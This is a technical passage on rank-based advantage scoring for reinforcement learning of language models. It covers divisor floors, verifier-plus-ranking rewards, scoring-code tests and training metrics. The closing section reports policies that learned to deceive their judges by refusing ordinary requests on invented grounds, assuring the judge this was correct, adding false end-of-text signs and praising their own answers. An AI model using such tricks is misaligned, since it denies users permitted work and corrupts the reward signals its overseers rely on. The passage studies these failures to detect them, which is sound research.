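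A batch-wide divisor can still become too small. If half the groups tie completely, the batch's standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.41, and the advantages in the other groups rise by the same factor. If 15 of 16 groups tie, the advantages in the remaining group rise fourfold. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw a related problem on easy mathematics, where the model's rewards became nearly uniform, the standard deviation collapsed and training became unstable. Removing the standard deviation from batch-wide normalisation helped there, but made little difference on hard problems, where the rewards stayed varied. Dividing by a slow running average of the batch's standard deviation, or using a fixed multiplier instead, avoids the problem.

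### A floor under the divisor

A floor on the divisor limits how much division can magnify small differences. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza et al., 2026) divides by the group's standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. This never magnifies differences between close rewards, but it can shrink widely spread ones, because the paper's reward is the sum of several parts and can vary by more than 1.

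The floor has to suit the reward's scale. Centred scores never have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with a floor of 1 the divisor would always be 1 and the scores would stay the same. The tiny constants that many programs add to the divisor, such as 0.00000001, prevent division by zero but are too small to usefully limit magnification. A floor of 0.25 reduces the advantage of the winner over seven tied answers from 2.65 to 2.

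A more principled option is to divide by the standard deviation that a strict ranking of the same size would have. Every strict ranking then has the same overall strength as it does under GRPO, and ties still make a group's scores smaller. The divisor depends only on K, so it needs no tuning. However, the case for it rests on arithmetic, and a trainer should test it against a fixed multiplier.

### Weights for small groups and a minimum size

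If small groups make training too noisy, the trainer can reduce their weight. Under the assumptions used above for the share of luck, multiplying centred scores by (K−1)/(K+1) minimises the average squared error in estimating each answer's true win rate. The factor is 0.33 for a pair, 0.6 for four answers and 0.78 for eight. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to every answer's record gives the same result.

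The drawback is that expected scores again depend on group size. If group size varies randomly, as when samples fail for technical reasons, this does little harm. But if the trainer ranks only correct answers, small groups come mainly from hard problems, which already produce fewer usable rankings, and the weights further reduce the signal from these problems.

A minimum size has the same drawback, but worse. The table shows how often a group of eight samples contains enough correct answers to rank.

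| Success rate | At least 2 correct | At least 4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 11% |
| 50% | 96% | 64% |
| 75% | over 99% | 97% |

Raising the minimum from two to four removes most of the ranking signal on problems that the model solves a quarter of the time. Discarding groups also makes the remaining ones unrepresentative. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this for training with verifiers, where trainers discard groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. With eight samples per group and a true success rate of 5%, the remaining groups have an average success rate of 15%. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

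A minimum of two correct answers per group is therefore best in most cases, with each group's ranking update averaged over its ranked answers. A trainer who needs larger groups can keep sampling until there are enough correct answers. Stopping at four doesn't bias the ranking among them, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on which is best. But reaching four takes 16 samples on average at a 25% success rate, so the trainer should first check whether the same compute would help more if used for additional prompts.

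## Adding ranking scores to a correctness reward

A verifier checks only the final answer, so it can reward a solution whose reasoning doesn't support that answer. Jia and colleagues give the example of a model that derives X = −11, then writes the correct answer, 10, and receives full reward.

Their remedy is to rank the answers that pass the verifier and add the centred score to the reward. The reward of answer i is

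$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda c_i & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

where c is the centred score among the correct answers and λ sets the weight of the ranking. A lone correct answer has c = 0. Jia and colleagues used λ = 1, so correct answers earn between 0.5 and 1.5. At that setting, the best correct answer can lead the worst one by 1 point, as much as an average correct answer leads an incorrect one.

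Any λ below 2 keeps every correct answer above every incorrect one. This matters because judges of quality often misjudge correctness. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same prompt 79% of the time, averaged across groups. A reward that let the model's scores outweigh the verifier's would therefore often favour wrong answers. The paper's method also keeps the reward model's scores within limits set by the verifier's result.

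### When a correct answer becomes less likely

Centred scores sum to zero, so the ranking moves reward from weaker correct answers to stronger ones without changing the total. The group's mean reward stays at p, the fraction of answers that are correct. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{correct}} = 1-p+\lambda c, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -p$$

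A correct answer ranked last without a tie has c = −0.5, so its advantage is negative when p exceeds 1 − λ/2. The table shows the case of eight sampled answers, λ = 1 and no ties.

| Correct answers | Best correct | Worst correct | Incorrect | Correct answers with a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 2 |
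| 7 | 0.63 | −0.38 | −0.88 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | – | 4 |

With four correct answers, the worst one has no effect on the update. With six, training makes the worst one less likely, and the fifth-best gets an advantage of −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. To avoid penalising any correct answer in a group that also contains incorrect ones, a trainer must keep λ at or below 2/N, which is 0.25 for eight samples.

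Adding the ranking also weakens the verifier's signal slightly, because it increases the standard deviation. With seven correct answers and one incorrect, GRPO gives the incorrect answer an advantage of −2.65 using the verifier's reward alone and −1.93 with the ranking added.

### Other ways to combine the two signals

A trainer can avoid choosing λ by putting all the answers in one ranking. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) ranks valid results above invalid ones, treats all invalid results as tied, and scores the whole list by pairwise comparison. But correctness may then affect the scores very little. If seven of eight answers are correct, the incorrect one scores 0.14 below the seventh, the same gap as between any other two neighbours. In Jia and colleagues' scheme with λ = 1, the incorrect answer would score 0.5 below the worst correct one, three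 times the gap between neighbouring correct answers.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software-engineering agents, scores both passing and failing attempts. It compares attempts within each class, limits the scores, and adds them to the verifier's reward so that every passing attempt stays ahead of every failing one. A group in which all attempts fail can then still provide a training signal, which it does not in Jia and colleagues' method. However, the best of eight failures then gets a positive advantage, which is useful if failures differ in how close they come to a solution but harmful if the judge merely prefers the most convincing one.

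### Why λ cancels when every answer is correct

If all the answers in a group are correct, their mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is λ times that of the centred scores, σ. GRPO then computes

$$A_i = \frac{(1+\lambda c_i)-1}{\lambda\sigma} = \frac{c_i}{\sigma}$$

The weight λ cancels out, so the best of eight strictly ranked answers gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst gets −1.53 whether λ is 1 or 0.01. The table shows the difference in standardised advantage between the best and worst correct answers in a group of eight.

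| Correct answers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.77 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2.20 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

A trainer who chooses λ = 0.1 presumably wants quality to act as a small bonus. It does so while at least one of the eight answers is wrong, but when all eight are correct, the effect of the ranking becomes ten times as large. All-correct groups are common on easy problems. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, compared with 10% of groups for a model that solves it 75% of the time.

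*APR* derives the same cancellation for a penalty on the text a model writes after settling on an answer. The penalty's weight still mattered over a whole training run, because many groups also contained wrong answers. In 250 steps of GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per token gave a 4.0% larger gain in accuracy than one of 0.0005, but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

The cancellation also limits a claim in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of rewards for reasoning plans. The study proves that a judge's scores add no information about quality when they are the same for every answer in a group, and extends this to nearly identical scores. The extension holds when the answers also differ in success. If they all succeed equally, standardisation magnifies even tiny differences between the judge's scores.

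### Keeping the weight meaningful

*APR* avoids the problem by training with DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all correct. In that study, DAPO took 50 steps to match the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. But the researchers attribute the speed to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong answers, so the result is little evidence that discarding groups helps. Discarding all-correct groups is also wasteful for a ranking reward, because a group of eight correct answers gives the judge the most to compare.

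Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the ranking's contribution at exactly λc in every group. This is the simplest solution, but it can fail when one reward is much smaller than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model trained without the division never produced the required format in the final test, whereas the one trained with ordinary GRPO did so 76% of the time. The division may have helped the model learn the format by magnifying the format reward in groups whose answers are equally correct, which is the same effect that cancels λ.

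GDPO standardises each reward separately, multiplies each result by its weight, adds them up and rescales the whole batch. In a group of eight correct answers, the verifier therefore contributes nothing and the ranking contributes in proportion to its weight, as intended. In mean results over five runs, GDPO raised correct formatting to 81% and average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

However, applying GDPO directly to centred scores would exaggerate rankings of only a few answers. If two of eight answers are correct, the centred scores are 0.5, −0.5 and six zeros, and standardising them gives the two correct answers 2 and −2. Centred scores already have a fixed scale, so it makes more sense to standardise only the verifier's marks and add a fixed multiple of the centred score. With a multiple of 1, correct answers score between 0.08 and 1.08 in a group with six correct, and between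 −0.5 and 0.5 in a group with eight correct. None of these studies tested this combination, so it is worth comparing with subtracting the mean alone.

Another option is to handle tied groups separately. For medical questions, *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantages when the rewards in a group differ and uses a comparison signal only when they are all equal. The trainer can then set the strength of that signal independently.

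### The main experiment

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four rewards, each for two passes through the training questions. One run used the verifier alone, and the others added a second reward with λ = 1. In one of these, a process reward model marked each reasoning step as right or wrong and averaged the marks. In the other two, gpt-oss-20b supplied separate scores in one and rankings in the other.

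The test was the same as in the comparison of spacings. Three of its five benchmarks cover mathematics, and two cover a broader range of subjects. Reliability-conditioned accuracy is the share of answers that were correct and, according to a language model, did not conflict with the reasoning.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
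| None (original model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Correctness alone | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Training on correctness alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but inconsistent solutions cancelled almost all of that gain. Four fifths of the test questions were multiple choice, and on these the typical failure was to reason towards one option and then choose another. Adding the ranking improved reliability-conditioned accuracy by 7.3 points over correctness alone. About 5 of those points came from fewer inconsistencies and 2.3 from more correct answers.

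The 5 points depend on the consistency judge, which makes recognisable mistakes. It reads only text, so it may report a conflict when options A to D are defined in the image. It may also miss that a model changed its answer near the end. Such errors affect all the models, but not necessarily equally. The metric also doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, so a flawed argument that leads to the correct answer counts as reliable. The 2.3-point gain in ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on this judge.

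The comparison was also made when the baseline was at its weakest. With the correctness reward alone, reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140, while the ranking method kept improving throughout training. A trainer who monitored consistency and stopped the baseline at its peak would have cut the ranking method's lead from 7.3 points to 3.5.

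Ranking's 2.4-point lead over separate scoring is less certain. More than half of it comes from one mathematics benchmark, WeMath, where ranking led by 7 points. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 1.3 points. Only the ranking judge had the reference answer, and the separate scorer apparently scored incorrect answers too, so a wrong but well-written solution could receive up to 1 point. A fairer test would give both judges the reference answer, have both assess only correct answers, and centre the separate scores the same way as the rankings.

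None of these results accounts for the compute used for judging, which can reverse a comparison. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that assesses each part of a solution by generating several continuations from it. After equal numbers of updates, this reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points. With equal training time it was 7.8 points behind, and with equal numbers of generated tokens it was 14.3 points behind, because the continuations used 91% of the tokens. One ranking call per group uses far less compute, but a comparison of rewards should still give the baseline the same total compute.

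### RLRR's smaller bonus

RLRR, the method of Niu and colleagues, also adds a ranking to a verifier's mark, but with a smaller weight and a limit on penalties. It orders the answers in a group by three criteria in turn:

1. Correct answers come before incorrect ones.
2. Among correct answers, shorter ones come first, in bands of 2,048 tokens.
3. Within a band, the order comes from a ranking model that reads four answers at a time.

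The reward for the answer in place r is

$$s_i + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\right)$$

where s is the verifier's mark, r_max is the last place and τ is 0.1. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, which keeps the bonus below τ.

With eight places, this curve barely separates the top three answers, although Niu and colleagues say it particularly boosts the top answers. The bonuses for places 1 to 8 are 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. The largest gaps are between places 4 and 7, so the curve mainly separates mediocre answers from weak ones.

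If all eight answers are correct, standardisation cancels τ just as it cancels λ, and the last answer would get an advantage of −1.58 despite being correct. RLRR prevents this by raising any correct answer's advantage to at least −0.001 and lowering any incorrect answer's to at most 0.001. In the all-correct group, the top four answers keep their advantages of 0.47 to 1.12, and the bottom four have advantages close to zero.

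The advantages in such a group no longer sum to zero, so the update mostly strengthens the correct answers the model happened to sample. This may make the model more accurate, but it may also reduce the variety of its solutions.

The table shows the main results for two reasoning models. "Ranks only" means that correctness affects the reward only through the order of the answers, with evenly spaced places.

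| Model and measure | GRPO | DAPO | RLRR, mark plus bonus | RLRR, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 53.4% | 54.0% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5B, logic puzzles | 12.5% | 17.6% | 24.8% | 18.8% |
| 1.5B, average tokens | 6,943 | 9,536 | 6,484 | 6,727 |
| 8B, mathematics | 62.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| 8B, logic puzzles | 54.3% | 63.3% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| 8B, average tokens | 6,567 | 5,871 | 5,025 | 5,287 |

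Keeping the verifier's mark as a separate part of the reward gave higher accuracy in three of the four comparisons and practically equal accuracy in the fourth. This supports adding a ranking to the mark over merging the two into one list, although the two versions also space their ranks differently.

The ablations, which removed one component at a time, used the smaller model. Removing the rule that correct answers come first lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1% to 45.7%. Removing the length rule left accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.2%, but made answers 5% longer. Large values of τ reduced accuracy, and the limits on advantages offset some of the drop.

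RLRR's advantage also depended on group size. In a separate comparison, it led GRPO by 0.4 points with four answers per group and by 1.0 with eight, but the two tied with sixteen, where fewer groups are all correct or all incorrect. The ranking model added 9% to training time (79.1 GPU-hours per 100 steps instead of 72.8), so using it probably takes less compute than doubling the number of samples.

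### When to penalise a weak but correct answer

In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct answer should never get a negative advantage. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so the model learns to avoid that answer.

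DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other and uses the result as a positive weight, so a long correct answer gets less encouragement than a short one but never a penalty. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this shortened answers by 51% with a 2.6% loss of performance, while a method with an ordinary length penalty shortened them by 38% with a 7.1% loss. DRPO also uses a different objective from GRPO's, so the absence of penalties may not explain the whole difference.

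The objection is weaker for centred scores. A length penalty lowers the average reward of the correct answers, to 0.51 in this example, whereas centring keeps it at 1. With λ = 1, the longest answer would get an advantage of 0 if the judge ranked it last. Centred scores penalise a correct answer only when most of the group is correct. In that case the model has other ways to solve the problem, so making this one less likely reduces accuracy only slightly.

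Penalizing a weak answer makes sense when it has a defect the model should unlearn, such as reasoning that contradicts the result or code that passes its tests by a trick. It makes less sense when the answer is merely longer or less elegant, because an unusual method may be the only one that works on a harder problem. For such answers, a trainer can keep λ at or below 2/N and either skip the all-correct groups or limit the penalties in them, as RLRR does.

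However, ranking does little to discourage lucky guesses. Their share of correct answers is highest on hard problems, where so few answers are correct that the formula doesn't penalise them. If two of eight answers are correct and both are guesses, the lower-ranked one still gets an advantage of 0.25 before scaling. When only one is correct, it isn't ranked, so a lone guess gets 0.875. If guessing is the main concern, the judge should also check each correct answer on its own and set the reward to 0 when the reasoning clearly doesn't support the result.

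## Checking the scores before and during training

A mistake in the scoring code rarely stops a training run, so the policy may learn from bad scores for days before anyone notices that the order was reversed or that tied answers got different scores. A few short tests catch most of these mistakes before training starts.

### Tests for the code

Centred scores should have these properties:

- The scores in a group sum to zero, apart from rounding error.
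- Answers in the same tier have equal scores.
- Reversing the order of the tiers changes the sign of every score and nothing else.
- Listing the answers in a different order doesn't change any answer's score.
- An empty group returns an empty list, a lone answer gets 0, and if all answers tie, they all get 0.

The ranking function in the Python library SciPy has five options for ties, and only one gives half-points. The table applies each option to the ranking {A}, {B, C}, {D}, with B listed before C. To get the scores, the program subtracts 1 from each rank, divides by K−1 and subtracts 0.5.

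| Option | A | B | C | D | Sum | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | none |
| min | 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.5 | −0.33 | sum, reversal |
| max | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.5 | 0.33 | sum, reversal |
| dense | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.5 | −0.67 | sum, reversal |
| ordinal | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.5 | 0 | equal scores, reversal, listing order |

The "ordinal" option breaks ties by position in the list. Its scores sum to zero, so a zero-sum test alone would miss the bug.

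Some errors pass every test on the list. If the program subtracts each group's calculated mean instead of 0.5, the "dense" option produces evenly spaced tiers, which have all five properties. So do the scores from a program that reads the judge's list upside down, although every sign is wrong. Only an example with a known result exposes these errors. The four-answer ranking is a poor choice, because evenly spaced tiers that run from 0 to 1 before centring give it the same scores as half-points. The following ranking works better:

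```
sampled answers:   A, B, C, D, E
judge's tiers:     {D}, {A, E}, {C}, {B}
expected scores:   0.125, -0.5, -0.25, 0.5, 0.125    # in the order A to E
```

The tiers are not in alphabetical order, so the test also fails if the program attaches scores to the wrong answers. Every score is a multiple of one eighth, which a computer stores exactly, so the test can require exact equality. A broader test can compare the results for all 633 possible rankings of one to five answers with SciPy's "average" option.

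Very small groups need testing because they are common when the judge ranks only correct answers. The tests should also cover the conversion of scores to advantages. Standardising a group of zeros needs a safeguard against division by zero, because the invalid result can otherwise spread through the gradient to every parameter. Averaging over the ranked answers needs the same safeguard in case no answers are ranked.

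### Why the reward curve is no guide

Trainers usually monitor a run by plotting the average reward, which should rise as the policy improves. Centred scores average 0 in every group, however good the answers become, so a curve that moves is a sign of a bug. If the trainer adds centred scores to a correctness reward, the average equals the share of correct answers and doesn't measure their quality.

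The average of rescaled tournament points can change during training without a matching change in quality. Yang and colleagues, who trained on such points, warn that this curve is not a reliable sign of convergence. They used it only to check that the reward calculation was working, and measured progress on separate tasks. In their knockout tournaments of eight reports, the average is 0.29 if one report wins every tournament and another never wins a match. With repeated tournaments and random verdicts, it would be about 0.45, so the curve could rise because the judge had become less reliable.

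A trainer has to measure progress on held-out tasks or against fixed answers. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used win rates within the group as the reward and tracked the policy by comparing it with GPT-4o. A trainer can instead compare the policy with the starting model's answers to several hundred held-out prompts. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point rise between checkpoints may be due to chance.

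The opponent should stay the same between checkpoints. If each checkpoint is compared only with its predecessor and the judge's preferences are cyclic, the policy can win every comparison and still end up back where it started. The evaluation should also use a different judge from the one in training, because a policy can learn to score higher with the training judge without getting better.

### What to log

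Four measurements show whether the ranking still provides a useful signal.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | Tied pairs as a share of all pairs | A rise if answers become alike or the judge stops seeing differences; a sudden fall to zero if the program loses ties |
| Group size | Number of ranked answers per group, including 0 and 1 | A fall if more answers fail a filter or more rankings are unreadable |
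| Agreement | Share of pairs with the same verdict when the judge ranks the group again in another order | A fall if the judge is guessing more often |
| Groups with no signal | Share of groups in which every centred score is 0 | A rise if the policy is learning less from the ranking |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* already logs the share of answers whose group has no spread in total reward. When a ranking is combined with a correctness reward, this figure understates how many groups get no signal from the ranking, because a group with only one correct answer has a spread in total reward but nothing to rank. At a success rate of 25% with eight samples, the trainer would report the 10% of groups with no correct answer, plus any in which all eight answers are correct and tied, but at least 37% of groups get no signal from the ranking. The trainer should therefore log the ranking scores separately.

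verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, documentation for software that trains image generators, treats a share persistently above one half as a warning. It adds that a fall in the average spread usually appears earlier. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains a policy while revising the list of criteria that it must meet, observed such a difference. The share of groups without spread was 24.2% at step 50 and 22.4% at step 700, while the average spread shrank steadily.

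The spread of centred scores is less informative, because it depends only on group size and ties. A judge that never declares a tie produces a standard deviation of 0.327 in every group of eight, even if it orders the answers at random. Agreement between repeated rankings is the only measurement in the table that would detect this random ordering. Ranking one group in twenty a second time adds only 5% more judge calls.

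Researchers often report agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, had two language models rank answers to 504 personal-finance questions several times in shuffled order. The two judges' combined rankings had a tau of 0.64. If there were no ties, they put about 82% of pairs in the same order. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is right, since one that always prefers the longer answer agrees with itself perfectly. Checking for that requires a small set of pairs with human verdicts.

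### Duplicates and the rest of the group

An answer's score also depends on which other answers are in the group. Suppose a judge ranks A, B, C and D without ties. Replacing B with three tied copies of B changes the centred scores as follows.

| | A | Each copy of B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of B | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Three copies of B | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

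C is no worse than before, but it now loses to four of five opponents instead of two of three.

Voting theorists consider this a fault. Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 criterion, independence of clones, requires that adding near-copies of one candidate not affect the chances of the others, and Borda's method fails it. With a single judge, copies change only the distances between scores, but when a trainer averages several judges' scores, they can also change the order. If two of three judges prefer A to B, A's average half-point score is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. If two slightly worse versions of B are then added, and every judge places them directly behind B, B's average rises to 0.78 and overtakes A's, which stays at 0.67. If the judges instead declare the three versions tied, each gets 0.44 and A stays ahead, which is another reason to allow ties.

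The voting view is right when the number of copies has no meaning, as in a set of anchors or a pool of answers from several models. A model that contributes five similar answers shouldn't count five times.

In policy-gradient training, the group is a sample of the policy's answers, and the score estimates an answer's win rate against that policy. Three copies of B are evidence that the policy writes B often. If the policy writes all four answers equally often, C's win rate is 0.375. If it writes B half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, that falls to 0.25. The drop reflects a real change, because C is now worse relative to what the policy usually writes.

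Removing duplicates would therefore distort the estimate. Giving all three copies the 0.17 that a single B receives would also make the group's scores sum to 0.33 instead of zero. Showing the judge each distinct text only once still makes sense, because it saves tokens and prevents the judge from ranking a text above its own copy. The program should then restore the copies as a tie before calculating the scores. The trainer should remove copies caused by a fault, such as a cache that keeps returning the same sample, because they are not evidence about the policy.

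Exact copies are easy to detect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which studies reward models trained on comparisons, merges them before training but points out that long texts rarely repeat word for word. A more realistic copy replaces an adjective with a synonym or changes the grammar slightly. Matching text doesn't reliably detect such copies, so the judge has to recognise them as ties.

How the judge ranks two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the group. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* lists this as a weakness of ranking whole groups, a method that brought no clear improvement in its preliminary experiments. To measure the effect, a trainer can remove one answer from each group in a sample, have the judge rank the remaining answers again, and count how many pairs change order.

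### A judge that passed its test and failed in training

Even a careful test of the judge can miss the comparisons that matter, as happened in Yu's experiment with crash descriptions. The task was a version of LunarLander that also required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad. The simulator's usual reward does not include this requirement, so the policy had to learn it from the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of how each flight still in progress went from then on.

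Before training, Yu tested the judge on pairs in which one craft landed on the left and the other on the right. It chose the left landing 98% of the time. But every flight crashed throughout all five training runs. Almost all the early comparisons were between two crashes, a case the test hadn't covered, and the original descriptions left out the velocity and leg contact that distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

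Yu added this information and trained five more policies. The table compares them with policies trained on the simulator's usual reward and on oracle comparisons, which come from the true objective.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, among flights that didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, with PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Oracle comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, original descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
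| Judge, richer descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the richer descriptions, the policies learned the requirement in all five runs, but 43% of their flights ended at the time limit. These flights count towards the 99% that finished on the left, most of which had not landed. The landing rate varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 percentage points either side of the average. During training, the judge agreed with the true objective on only 60% to 69% of comparisons.

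A test before training should therefore use groups the starting policy has produced, and report accuracy separately for pairs of failures, pairs of successes and mixed pairs. Suppose the judge is right on 98% of left–right pairs and on 53% of all other pairs, which is its accuracy on nearly equal crashes. If left–right pairs make up 5% of the comparisons, its overall accuracy is only about 55%. The trainer should repeat the test at later checkpoints, because the mix of pairs changes as the policy improves. A language model usually starts out more competent than an untrained landing policy, but on hard tasks most of its early comparisons may also be between failures.

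### Answers that deceive the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can also fail when a policy searches for answers the judge overrates. Liu and colleagues studied this with gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the reference judge. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, trained policies with those judges, and then scored the results with the reference judge. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

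Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to decline ordinary requests on invented grounds and to add text assuring the judge that this was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. GPT-4.1, which judged the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, also preferred these answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the pattern didn't solve the problem.

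The judges' accuracy before training didn't predict these outcomes. Agreement with the reference judge, where 1 is perfect, was 0.897 for a judge that gave scores immediately using written criteria for each prompt, and 0.893 for a reasoning judge. Yet only the reasoning judge led to policies that the reference judge rated highly.

Ranking doesn't remove the risk. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compared two answers, using each answer's win rate within its group as the reward, which equals the half-point score when there are no ties. The policy trained with a reasoning judge again learned to deceive, this time by adding false signs that the text had ended, praising its own answer, and inventing requirements that the answer met. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger model o3. The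 policy trained on separate scores had reached only 39.1% on the difficult prompts, but its judge was smaller, so this doesn't prove that comparisons are easier to exploit.

Centring limits a deceptive answer's score to 0.5. But if a trick beats every honest answer, an answer gets that maximum whenever it is the only one in its group to use the trick, so training keeps making the trick more common. Once every answer uses it, the average score is still 0, and the tie rate and agreement may look normal.

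People therefore need to read a random sample of answers at every evaluation, even when the scores look good. Sudden improvements deserve particular attention because, in the experiments with separate scores, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Simple automatic counts also help. For example, counting refusals of harmless requests would probably have exposed the policy that declined ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues also suggest combining several judges and training them on deceptive answers, though they tested neither. Tasks with checkable answers provide a more independent test, because a verifier that compares a number or runs a program is unaffected by persuasive text around the answer.
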